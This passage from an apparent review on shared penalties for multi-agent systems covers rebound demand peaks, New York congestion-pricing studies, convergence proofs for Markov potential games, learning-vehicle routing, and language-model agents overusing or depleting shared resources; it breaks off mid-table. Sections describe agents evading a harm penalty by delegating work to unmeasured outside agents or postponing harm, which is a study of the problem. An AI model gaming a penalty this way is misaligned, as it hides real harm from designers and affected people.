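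Automated devices can create such a peak even without a price signal. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) describes a trial with 74 heated buildings in which operators throttled the heat pumps for an hour. When the operators then released all the pumps at once, their combined load reached 64.8 kW as they restored normal temperatures. When the operators released them one after another, the load stayed below 32.6 kW. In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues warned that when software agents each optimise one home's energy use without coordination, the homes can become too alike and produce new peaks.

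The new peak may largely disappear if the price responds to it. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 38 simulations of cars that charge when electricity is cheap, and found that 34 held prices fixed regardless of how many cars charged. Hirth then simulated 100 German households, half of them with such a car. With fixed prices, the highest load on the local grid rose by 260%, even after adjustment for the extra electricity the cars use. When charging raised the national price in the hours when many cars charged, the increase was 5%. The cars spread out because each cheap hour became more expensive as more cars used it.

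There are two reasons for caution about that result. First, the price follows national demand, so it can't protect a neighbourhood with far more electric cars than the rest of the country. When only a quarter of local grids had this many cars, their peak rose by about three quarters. Second, Hirth calculates the equilibrium directly, assuming that owners foresee prices and electricity retailers correctly anticipate how owners will respond, so the model can't show overshooting. If cars all reacted to yesterday's prices, they could keep shifting together to a different hour each night, which would make the displacement temporary instead of permanent. Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't anticipate the response.

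### To another place

Since January 5, 2025, New York City has charged most cars $9 at peak times to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street. Two riverside highways are exempt. Many residents feared that traffic and pollution would move to other neighbourhoods, particularly in the Bronx. The MTA, the transit authority that runs the toll, reported in its anniversary statement *ICYMI* (2026) that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year and traffic fell by 11%.

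Most of the traffic studies found that the toll did not push congestion elsewhere. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to estimate that speeds rose by 11% inside the zone. Speeds also rose outside it, especially on roads that drivers often take to reach it. A driver who gives up a trip into Manhattan also frees space on the roads that lead there, so the toll reduced congestion where nobody pays it. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, compared the two sides of the 60th Street boundary. Car traffic near the boundary fell by about 21% and ambulance travel times by 5–6%, with little sign that congestion had moved to adjacent areas.

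Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, forecast how much people would have travelled without the toll and compared this with what happened. Overall travel was nearly 10% below the forecast inside the zone and less than 2% above it outside, so some trips may have moved. The increase outside did not cancel the fall inside, and citywide travel was still about 2 million trips below the forecast. Bus and subway use rose in both areas.

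Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, found the strongest hint of diverted traffic, a 25% increase on a few bridge segments after the toll began. But some of those segments lead into the tolled zone, so diversion would have reduced traffic on them. The study's main comparison covers only a few road segments, and its estimate is not statistically significant. The study also found essentially no change on streets just north of the zone.

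The evidence on pollution is harder to interpret. The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) used a full year of measurements, including some from neighbourhoods where planners had thought truck traffic might increase. Smart Cities Dive reports that the study tracked 73 sites outside the zone. To account for weather and wider trends, the study used a comparison site on a busy expressway with no parallel routes for diverted drivers. It found that the toll had no significant effect on pollution inside the zone or in the neighbourhoods at risk, though levels of one pollutant near the Brooklyn–Queens Expressway fell less than expected.

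That is reassuring about pollution but is weaker evidence about traffic. Vehicles produce only about 14% of the city's fine particles, so 10% more traffic in a neighbourhood with that share would raise its particle pollution by only about 1.4%, which a monitor could easily miss. An earlier Cornell University study found a much larger improvement in the zone, with pollution down 22% within six months and smaller drops in all five boroughs, according to Streetsblog NYC's *How congestion pricing proved the haters wrong* (2026). A drop of that size is hard to attribute to 11% less traffic. The two studies differ on how much the toll cleaned the air in Manhattan, but neither found that it made the air elsewhere clearly worse.

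Displacement can also distort the comparison meant to detect it. If five trips move from the tolled zone to a nearby comparison area, the gap between the two grows by ten, and the toll appears to have removed ten trips when it only moved five. Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with mobile phone data in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*. When they compared Manhattan with areas 5 to 15 km away, visits seemed to have fallen by 6.5%. But half of the commuters who work in the zone live more than 13 km from their jobs, so the toll also affected many people in the comparison areas. When they instead chose comparison areas that exchange few travellers with the zone, they found no significant change in total visits.

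This appears to conflict with the 10% fall in travel that Li and colleagues report. One team counts trips and the other counts visits to shops and other destinations, and they use different methods to estimate what would have happened without the toll.

### To other people and other kinds of harm

Total harm can stay stable while the people who bear it change. Joseph and colleagues found that visits to Manhattan grocery stores fell by 7.9% and shopping visits by 8.5%. Visits by people from the lowest-income neighbourhoods fell by 4.3%, while those from higher-income neighbourhoods did not change. A missed shopping trip isn't necessarily a harm, since the shopper may have found somewhere just as good nearby. But if they didn't, an evaluation that counted only cars, or only total visits, would not detect the loss.

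Artificial agents can shift harm to other agents by delegating work. Suppose method B means paying 2 to an outside agent that does the job by method A, and the penalty counts only harm by the four original agents. Each of them would keep 8 and would delegate once λ passed 0.5, as before. Measured harm would fall to zero, but true harm would stay at 4 per job. A shared penalty on total harm, including harm by outside agents, removes this incentive because delegating doesn't change the total. Formulas that assign blame to individual agents need to trace each delegated job back to the agent that delegated it.

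Protecting one agent can also burden another. In a simulation by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, a learning agent has to cross a grid where a second agent keeps a garden and loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. The learner walks around the garden if it gives this loss a weight of 1. If the weight is 10, it also builds a fence, which loses it 50 and forces a third agent to take a longer route. If the third agent would have crossed the garden once, the fence prevents a loss of 20 but causes more than twice that in losses.

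### Harm that builds up

Some harm accumulates and causes damage later. A penalty may not deter this harm even if the designer measures it perfectly, because reinforcement learners usually discount, which means they give less weight to later rewards and penalties. Suppose λ = 1, the penalty covers both methods, and each round of delay reduces the weight of a penalty by 10%. If B's 9 units of harm appear at once, the agents choose A. If they appear 15 or more rounds later, they count for less than 2 when the agents choose, and B becomes more attractive. Zheng and colleagues' simulated taxpayers exploited timing differently, by moving income between years.

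Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated pollution that accumulates. An agent moves along a line towards a goal and can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute moderately, or take a detour that takes extra time but cleans up earlier pollution. Pollution harms a second party at every step and again at the end. Without a subsidy, the agent was rewarded only for arriving quickly, so it learned to go fast, and pollution built up. When the second party paid it a fixed subsidy for taking the detour, the agent took it more often and earlier. Final pollution fell, and the two parties' combined reward rose.

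The agent received the subsidy immediately, so discounting couldn't weaken it as it could a charge on final pollution. Helou's experiment supports the idea that agents ignore accumulating harm unless somebody gives them a reason not to. But it had only one learner and used a subsidy instead of a penalty, so it doesn't test whether several agents under a shared penalty would postpone their harm.

A penalty on the accumulated amount reacts late, so it can cause oscillation, as the averaged readings did in the queues. A penalty applied only when the task ends can be worse because, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out, an agent may avoid ever finishing. They prove that the agent will finish if finishing is possible, every step reduces its total reward, and it doesn't discount the future.

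### Closing the outlets

Penalising total harm, rather than total activity, prevents agents from gaining by moving harm between places the designer measures. When the robots crowded into one of two identical corridors, harm nearly doubled but the number of trips stayed the same, so a charge on total trips would not have discouraged the crowding. Hirth describes a simulation by Flath and Gottwalt in which the price followed the load on the small grid that had to carry it. Peak load fell well below its level under a flat price, whereas a price that ignored the cars' response had raised it more than tenfold.

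Measuring more outlets helps most when the designer picks the ones agents are likely to use. Before New York's toll began, planners listed the places where trucks might divert, and this guided the extra monitoring. Designers of artificial agents can similarly work out which alternatives become profitable as λ rises, although agents that learn by trial and error may find one that nobody listed.

Random delays can keep agents from all acting at once, but only if the delays are long enough. The UK's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require charge points to wait a random time of up to 10 minutes by default, and to be able to wait up to 30. If every car needs an hour of charging, a 10-minute spread prevents a sudden jump in load, but all the cars still charge together for the next 50 minutes. Starts would have to be spread over four hours to cut the peak to a quarter.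 The cars in the Alberta trial charged for about four hours a day. To finish within the eight cheap hours of the night, every car would have to start in the first four, so all of them would be charging at the midpoint.

Scheduling worked better there. In a third group, an app had cars on the same transformer take turns charging. Overloading fell by 66% in the expensive hours without rising in the cheap ones, and the highest load was 17% below the control group's. Owners overrode the schedule in fewer than 1% of cases. Twenty owners dropped out, compared with nine in the discount group, but a software problem had disconnected nine of the 20.

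Designers who can't list every kind of harm could penalise its consequences instead. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues reduce an agent's reward when it leaves others less able to do what they want. Method B's 9 units would then count if they hindered anyone, even if no sensor measured them. In one of their kitchen tests, cooking with peanuts left traces that would stop a cook with an allergy from cooking there. An agent that considered only its own future abilities gave the kitchen a quick clean, which was not enough, while one that considered the next cook took one more step and disinfected it.

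This approach needs good information about what others want, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong beliefs could make the agent's behaviour harmful. The weight is also hard to set. In another test, the learner first returned a shared key with little loss to itself, but at high weights it carried materials for the next agent, and the two agents' average reward fell. These tests had only one learner, and several agents learning under such a penalty could start to overshoot again.

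## Do reinforcement learning agents settle down in practice?

Most of the agents discussed so far knew their best response or the exact slope of their reward. Reinforcement learners have to estimate these from experience, often in an environment that their own actions change. Researchers have proved that such agents can still settle if the game has a potential and the learning steps are small enough, but in traffic simulations, learning vehicles have often failed to settle.

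### Potential games with changing states

A robot that leaves a shelf in a corridor changes what every robot can do next, so its policy affects later rewards as well as the current one. The value of a policy is the expected sum of all its rewards, where each round of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Write V_i(π_i, π_−i) for the value to agent i when it follows policy π_i and the others follow π_−i. The game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that, from every starting state and for every agent that alone changes its policy,

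V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(π_i, π_−i).

This is the earlier definition with policies in place of actions and values in place of rewards. A game with a shared penalty meets it if each agent's task value, B_i, depends only on that agent's own policy. Agent i's total value is B_i − λD, where D is the expected discounted harm, and the sum of all the B_i minus a single λD is a potential.

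The condition fails if one agent can change what another is able to earn. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. Agent A earns 2 per round in state 0, and agent B earns 2 per round in state 1, whatever they do. Each state alone is a potential game, since no action affects the immediate reward. But the state changes whenever the agents choose different actions. In state 0, A wants to match B's action and B wants to differ. In state 1 these preferences reverse, so each agent keeps adjusting to the other. A shared penalty for being in state 1 would stop this only if it exceeded 2 per round for each agent, because B would then prefer state 0 too. The two-site game had the same kind of threshold.

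### What the proofs guarantee

Leonardos and colleagues let every agent take a gradient step on its own policy in the same round. When an agent alone changes its policy, its value and Φ change equally, so they have the same slope in that direction. The agents' separate steps therefore amount to a single gradient step on Φ, which raises Φ if the step is small enough. This deals with simultaneous moves, which the definition of a potential does not cover. If the agents know the slopes exactly, the proof uses a step size of

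η = (1 − γ)³/(2nγA),

where A is the largest number of actions available to any agent. Like the limit for gradient learners in the main example, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also shrinks quickly as agents look further ahead. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a thousand times smaller.

*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduces a learning rule whose convergence time doesn't explicitly depend on the number of states. The ordinary gradient rule scales each update by how often agents visit a state, so they learn slowly about states they rarely visit. The new rule drops this scaling. When there are too many states to list, the agents estimate values with a linear formula, which the proof assumes can represent the true values.

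Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied natural policy gradient in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*. In a game with only one state, this method is the exponential rule that made the robots cycle between two corridors. Sun and colleagues proved that it raises the potential in every round of such a game if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is below 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 agents.

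The table compares the convergence rates. Here ε is the most that any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone.

| Result | What the agents know | Rounds or samples needed | Increase when ε halves | Step size shrinks as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact slopes | 1/ε² | 4 times | 1/n |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Samples | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | 1/n |
| Ding and colleagues | Exact values | 1/ε² | 4 times | 1/n |
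| Ding and colleagues | Samples | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | 1/n |
| Sun and colleagues | Exact values | 1/ε, after an initial period | 2 times | 1/√n |

The fastest rate requires the strongest assumptions. The values must be exact, the possible resting points must be isolated from one another, and each agent's best action must end up clearly better than its second best. The bound also grows as 1/c, where c is the lowest probability that any agent gives to its best action during learning, so an agent that has almost stopped trying a good action can take a very long time to return to it.

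All these rates describe the average round or the best one. Sun and colleagues point out that the amount some agent could still gain by changing its policy can rise temporarily, even while the agents are converging. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary round may therefore get worse policies than the agents had earlier.

Recent work comes closer to the situation of independent learners. In Etesami's *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), agents learn from one realised cost per step, with no pauses or restarts. The game needs only an approximate potential, but the agents must keep visiting every state. Over T steps, the average gain an agent could still get by changing its own policy falls roughly as T^(−2/15), down to a floor that depends partly on how inexact the potential is. Halving the part above the floor takes about 180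 times as many steps. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the rate improves to T^(−1/4), and halving takes 16 times as many steps. Etesami applies the method to congestion games and to users who send jobs to shared machines. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) requires no potential, but each agent's own state must develop independently of the others.

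For larger groups, *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (2024) also proves that a step size proportional to 1/√n is enough for a closely related rule.

Step sizes proven to guarantee convergence can be far smaller than necessary. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents that each chose one of four places and earned more when others chose the same place. If more than four gathered in one place, every agent's reward fell by a large fixed amount until the agents had spread out to two per place. This works like a shared penalty that continues after the crowding ends. The formula gave a step size of about 10⁻⁸, but the agents converged in all ten runs with a step size of 10⁻⁴, which is about ten thousand times larger, and ended with four in each of the two best places. With 10⁻³ they did not converge consistently, so a designer who found a good step size by trial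 might have little room to increase it.

### Ten learning vehicles on two routes

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers who make the same trip every day. Route 0 is shorter, but its cars must give way to cars from route 1. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if everyone uses route 0 and 65.9 if everyone uses route 1, and both patterns are equilibria. The human drivers first had 200 days to settle into one of these patterns, and then some of them switched to learning vehicles. Each vehicle's reward depended only on its own travel time, so there was no shared penalty, but every choice still affected the other drivers.

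A single learning vehicle found the best route with every algorithm tested. When ten vehicles learned at once and the other 12 drivers kept their routes, only two of the seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, succeeded. Both are forms of proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far a policy can move in one update. They needed about 6,000 simulated days to reproduce the good equilibrium and about 1,000 to reproduce the bad one. Although 6,000 days is a long time for commuters, the vehicles updated their policies only once every 40 days, so it amounts to about 150 updates, which is not an unusual amount of training for a learning algorithm.

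With the other five algorithms, the vehicles' choices stayed close to an even split. In runs that started from the good equilibrium, the average trip in the final test took 67 to 72 seconds, longer than if everybody had used the worse route. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning vehicles.

Convergence didn't guarantee a good result either. When the human drivers could also change routes, IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but the traffic moved from the good equilibrium towards the bad one. The average trip then took 70 seconds with IPPO and 72 with MAPPO.

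These failures are not clear evidence of overshooting. Cars on route 0 wait for cars on route 1, so route 0 gets worse as more cars choose route 1. This encourages drivers to choose the same route as the others, which is why there are two equilibria. In the crowded corridors, by contrast, robots benefited from avoiding one another, and each joint correction sent them past the even split. Psarou and colleagues suggest other causes. For instance, QMIX and VDN are designed for teams with a common reward, whereas these vehicles were selfish.

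### Charging vehicles for the delays they cause

A second study tested whether a marginal charge, which covers only the harm an agent adds, would help. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, repeated each day's traffic without one of the vehicles and measured how much faster the others would have travelled. In effect, a vehicle then tried to minimise

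own travel time + β × (sum of tanh(delay to each other driver)).

The tanh function limits how much any one delay can count. A 2-second delay counts as 0.96 and a 20-second delay as 1, so the charge depends mainly on how many drivers the vehicle slows down. At β = 200, the weight used in the main experiments, delaying one driver by 2 seconds counts against a vehicle more than three times as much as its own entire trip.

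The table gives average travel times in seconds on the two-route network. The charge here covered only delays to the other learning vehicles. Traffic was deterministic, so the same choices always led to the same travel times.

| Algorithm | Vehicles, selfish | Vehicles, with charge | Human drivers, vehicles selfish | Human drivers, vehicles charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent deep Q-learning | 64.1 | 56.8 | 70.3 | 50.9 |
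| MAPPO | 62.0 | 57.8 | 64.4 | 51.9 |
| UCB | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.7 |

UCB is a simple rule that favours routes with good results or few trials. The human drivers never changed routes, so their entire gain came from the vehicles' choices. Results were similar when traffic varied randomly and when the charge also covered delays to human drivers.

Training in the second study lasted hundreds of days instead of 8,000. With the charge, the UCB and MAPPO vehicles came close to the best outcome after about 100 days. Selfish MAPPO vehicles did not get that close, although they had in the first study after thousands of days. The second study therefore shows that the charge speeds up learning, but not that selfish vehicles would never settle.

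Some of the improvement may also come from the size of the rewards. UCB explores less when differences in reward are large compared with its bonus for untested routes, and a weight of 200 makes those differences much larger. Multiplying the selfish reward by a large constant would show how much of the improvement comes from reward size rather than concern for others.

The small network can't show whether the charge resolves conflicts between vehicles, because route 0 is best for each driver and for the whole group. Psarou and colleagues also argue that the charge leaves the equilibrium unchanged. They checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten vehicles' choices and found the same single equilibrium for weights up to 100. In their general argument, they assume that a route change that shortens a vehicle's own trip doesn't lengthen the others' trips overall. This is often false in congestion.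 Suppose a shortcut saves one driver 10 seconds but delays five others by 6 seconds each. A selfish vehicle takes it, but a charged vehicle avoids it once β exceeds 2. The charge has then changed the equilibrium, which is normally the purpose of a penalty.

The two optima do differ in the second study's larger test, on the road network of Saint-Arnoult. Ten of the 111 travellers used learning vehicles, each of which had three possible routes and learned for 300 days with β = 0.3. When the charge covered delays to everyone, total travel time fell from 27,493.92 to 27,488.84 seconds, or about 0.02%. When it covered only delays to other learning vehicles, the total was 0.89 seconds higher than with selfish vehicles. Six of the ten vehicles had shorter trips under the wider charge, but one of them accounted for 7.1 seconds of the group's total gain of 7.2 seconds.

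The differences in total travel time are well within the variation of the selfish runs, which had a standard deviation of 15.6 seconds. The standard deviation was only 0.7 seconds under the wider charge, so the charge may have made the outcome more consistent without noticeably improving the average. A large improvement was unlikely with so few learning vehicles.

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated a larger group in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*. About a third of 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör switched to vehicles that learned by deep Q-learning. One of the six reward schemes depended only on the average travel time of everyone on the road around the same time, which made it close to a pure shared penalty. Another weighted this average and the vehicle's own travel time equally. Vehicles shortened their trips by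 up to 5%, and some schemes were harder to learn than others. Limiting the average to nearby traffic removes some noise but ignores delays that spread further.

### Telling oscillation from other problems

When harm or travel time stays too high, the cause may be exploration noise, slow learning, a bad equilibrium or true oscillation. These causes can look alike on a chart, but they give different results in three tests.

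| Cause | Stop all learning | Let one agent learn while the others stay fixed | Halve the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise | Fluctuations continue until exploration is switched off | Little gain | Fluctuations continue |
| Slow learning | The trend stops | The agent improves | Progress takes about twice as long |
| Bad equilibrium | Nothing changes | The agent can't improve | Nothing changes |
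| Oscillation | The swings stop | The agent improves, but in a direction that depends on when the others stopped | The swings shrink or disappear, perhaps after several halvings |

The second test shows whether the agents are at an equilibrium. With λ = 0.25 in the main example, all four agents work at 6, and an agent that learns while the others are fixed will stay there even though harm is far too high. If the agents are cycling between 0 and 6, the result depends on when the others are fixed. The learning agent learns to stop if they are fixed at 6, but to work at 6 if they are fixed at 0. It should start with fresh exploration, because an agent that has almost stopped trying a better action may seem to be at an equilibrium when it is only learning slowly.

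Changing the step size distinguishes slow learning from oscillation, because a smaller step makes slow learners slower but can let oscillating learners settle. Four gradient learners halve their common error about every 14 rounds with a step of 0.01, and about every 27 rounds with a step of 0.005. Forty learners cycle with a step of 0.1. They still cycle at 0.05, because each round multiplies a small error by −1.05. At 0.025 the factor is −0.025, so they converge almost at once.

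Fluctuations much larger than independent choices would produce also suggest that the agents are moving together, although the agents could be reacting to the same outside event. For example, if ten vehicles each choose between two routes by an independent coin toss, the number on route 0 has a standard deviation of about 1.6. If all ten switch back and forth together, the standard deviation is 5.

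These tests would help to explain the first routing study. A bad equilibrium is an unlikely cause of the even split when the human drivers stay on route 0, because the second study found only one equilibrium in that situation. The remaining explanations are slow or failed learning, persistent random choice and oscillation. Psarou and colleagues describe some of the reward curves as oscillatory, but their data processing would hide a fast cycle. They recorded every tenth day, then averaged ten records at a time, so each point covers about 100 days. A cycle in which the vehicles reverse their choices at every update would take 80 days, and this averaging would shrink it to a fifth of its size or less. Averaging ten separate runs would typically shrink it further, to about a third of that, if the runs were out of step.

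Designers should therefore keep the unsmoothed record of each run, with at least one reading per update, and chart each option separately, as with the two corridors. Some measures can also hide cycling. Leonardos and colleagues chart the distance between the agents' current policies and their final ones. This distance reaches zero at the end of every run, even if the agents are still cycling. The paper's evidence of convergence is stronger than that chart alone because all ten runs ended in the same pattern.

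If the designer can measure task rewards as well as harm, the potential Φ is better to chart than harm alone, because harm can fall and rise again even as the agents converge. If Φ repeatedly falls by more than noise would cause, the steps are probably too large.

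## How do groups of language-model agents behave around a shared limit?

A language-model agent uses a large language model to read a description of its situation and choose an action. Researchers have tested groups of these agents on resources with a fixed capacity and on reserves that can run out. These limits resemble a shared penalty because each agent's result depends on what all of them do, but they differ. An agent that avoids a crowded resource usually loses nothing, whereas under a shared penalty it would still be penalized for the crowding. A capacity limit also has no effect until the agents cross it, while the harm in the main example grows with every unit of activity.

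Language-model agents also adapt differently from the learners in earlier sections. In these experiments, the model's weights (the internal numbers set by training) stay fixed, and an agent adapts through changes to the text the model reads, such as a record of recent rounds, or to a setting outside the model.

### The bar problem

Most of the capacity experiments go back to a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994 about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, a visit is enjoyable only if attendance stays below a threshold, and people must decide each week whether to go, based on past attendance and without talking to one another. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang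 turned the puzzle into the minority game, in which players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Simple players with different strategies can keep attendance near capacity in such games.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) both test language models on a version of this problem, with the same scoring. If the number of users is within the capacity C, each user scores +1 and each agent that stayed away scores −1. If it exceeds C, the scores are reversed.

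Each option's score depends only on how many agents choose it, so this is a congestion game, and agents that took turns changing their choices to improve their scores would eventually stop switching. They could stop with exactly C users, but also with C + 1, because a user that left would bring the number down to C, where staying away loses, and so would score −1 either way. The scoring rule therefore allows permanent overload, and when capacity is scarce, overload can even produce more winners. With seven agents and a capacity of 2, a round with two users has two winners, but a round with three users has four. Mori and Johnson work out a similar case with three agents and a capacity of 1. Independent agents produce the most winners if each uses the resource half the time, which overloads it in 50% of rounds. If each used it a third of the time, overload would fall to 26%.

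### Seven small models

Johnson ran seven agents on small, old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters and varied the capacity from 1 to 6. In each round a model reads how many agents used the resource in recent rounds, for instance "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. A program outside the model adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to numbers within the capacity. If that sum is F, the agent uses the resource with probability

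pF + (1 − p)(1 − F).

At p = 1 the agent follows its model's forecast, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. The agents don't know the capacity or how many agents there are. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Does p adapt? | Do agents form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
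| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

The results for levels 1 and 2 can be calculated. For the other levels, Johnson ran 20 simulations of 500 rounds at each capacity. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most, so learning and diversity both increased overload compared with the simplest design. When capacity was above about 60% of the number of agents, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overload. In groups of 11 and 15, the crossover also came when capacity was near half the number of agents.

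This is weaker evidence against learning than it seems. Only p adapts, and at level 4 it changes by small random amounts. At level 1, the experimenter gives each agent the access probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, and the agent tosses a coin with that probability. Agents at the other levels would have to discover this rate. With seven agents and a capacity of 1, the coin tosses overload the resource in about 26% of rounds, compared with 91.5% at level 5. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to use "identical cheap firmware", but the firmware would have to be programmed with both numbers.

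The results at high capacity are good at level 5 because the average number of users stays around three or four even when there is room for more. These groups rarely exceed a capacity of 6, but they leave much of it unused. At level 1, the agents try to fill the capacity of 6 and exceed it in about 34% of rounds.

### Three groups or one herd

At level 5, the agents tend to split into two groups of three and one agent on its own. Johnson argues that this limits how far total demand can swing. If the members of a group always act together, the group's contribution to the variance of demand grows with the square of its size. Groups of 3, 3 and 1 give 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, while a single group of seven gives 49.

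The next table applies this argument to a capacity of 2. It assumes that groups decide independently and that each uses the resource with probability 2/7, so average demand always equals the capacity. The last column shows the average of X²/2, the harm in the main example, where X is now the number of users.

| How the agents act | Variance of demand | Rounds over capacity | Average X²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
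| Seven separate agents | 1.4 | 32% | 2.7 |
| Groups of 3, 3 and 1 | 3.9 | 49% | 3.9 |
| One herd of seven | 10 | 29% | 7.0 |

The smaller groups reduce the variance and the average harm, but they exceed the capacity more often than the herd because either group of three is enough to overload the resource. The herd rarely overloads it, but does so with all seven agents at once. The variance argument therefore suits a penalty that grows with the size of the overload better than it suits Johnson's measure, which counts overloaded rounds. In the experiment, forming groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce. With 15 agents, it lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10. Lower variance alone does not explain the reduction. Johnson's other explanation, that overload depends on whether the groups fit within the capacity, is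 easier to reconcile with a count of overloaded rounds.

### Larger models that ask too often

Mori and Johnson used commercial models in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of 1 or 2. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and saw attendance for the last five to ten rounds. With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8%, and agents choosing by independent coin tosses would do so in 31.25%.

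Mori and Johnson attribute the surges to similar reasoning over the same short history. If the bar has been empty for two rounds, every agent may conclude that it will be empty again. They show that if every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of demand is multiplied by

1 + (N − 1)ρ.

With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large as with independent agents.

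However, correlation cannot explain the whole result. An overloaded round has at least three users, so overload in 72.5% of rounds means an average of at least 2.175 users per round, which is above the capacity however the agents coordinate. The larger models were requesting the resource too often, and perhaps also at the same time. Nearly half of the 154 agents across all the runs belonged to a type that requested it in about 85% of rounds. In groups of three whose prompts described every agent as an optimist, overload reached 89%, although the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated by Mori and Johnson's measure. Groups of cautious agents had 25% overload. The frequent overload among optimists looks more like a bad steady state than an oscillation, and the scoring rule allows such a state.

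The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in personality prompts and in how they added randomness, as well as in model size. They also report that 19 of the 20 agents in their large-model experiments with four agents belonged to a type that took part in overload in only about 21% of rounds on average. If the 72.5% figure comes from those experiments, the two results conflict, because with three or more users in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent would have taken part in overload in at least 54% of rounds.

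Agents that can talk may do somewhat better. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) studies 20 agents that can communicate, and Mori and Johnson report that attendance fluctuated slightly above the threshold.

### A reserve that runs out

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests a shared resource in which damage from one round carries over to the next, unlike a fixed capacity, which is fully available again each round. Four copies of one model act as households that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each household can store its own surplus, contribute to the reserve, reduce its demand or draw from the reserve at night. Each is instructed to maintain its own electricity service. It can see the state of the reserve but not what the others do, and it cannot communicate with them.

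The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and renews fastest when it is half full. Together, the households need 11 kWh from it per round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept this need constant and varied how fast the reserve renews. They ran three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) ten times each per condition, for a total of 180 runs. The shortfall in the table is how far the reserve was below the level of fastest renewal, averaged over the rounds.

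| Fastest renewal per round | Average shortfall, range across models |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% to 0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 13% to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% to 58% |

In the last condition, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the reserve almost completely. An empty reserve doesn't renew itself, and the agents didn't contribute enough to restore it, so it collapsed instead of oscillating. A small sacrifice at the start would have been enough to close the gap between 11 and 9.17 kWh. Each household would have given up about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of its night-time demand of 10 kWh. But at least 93% of the emergency grid power was used in the second half of the run.

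Self-interest alone does not account for the collapse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued a result 5% less for each round of delay. At 10% they would deplete it, much as the models did. This doesn't show that the models discount the future, since poor planning or misunderstanding how the reserve renews would produce the same behavior. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help the other two models. The agents received no history of earlier rounds, so they could respond to a falling reserve but had no record of how their own choices had affected it.

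### Hundreds of agents

Querying a language model for every decision is expensive, which keeps most groups small. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had three models write 9,216 strategies in advance, each first in words and then as a computer program. Half of the prompts asked for strategies that served the group and half for selfish ones. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of up to 256.

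A simulation of adaptation included 512 users who tended to copy the model and kind of prompt used by those with higher payoffs. After 2,000 generations of copying, the results depended strongly on group size. The table shows total welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
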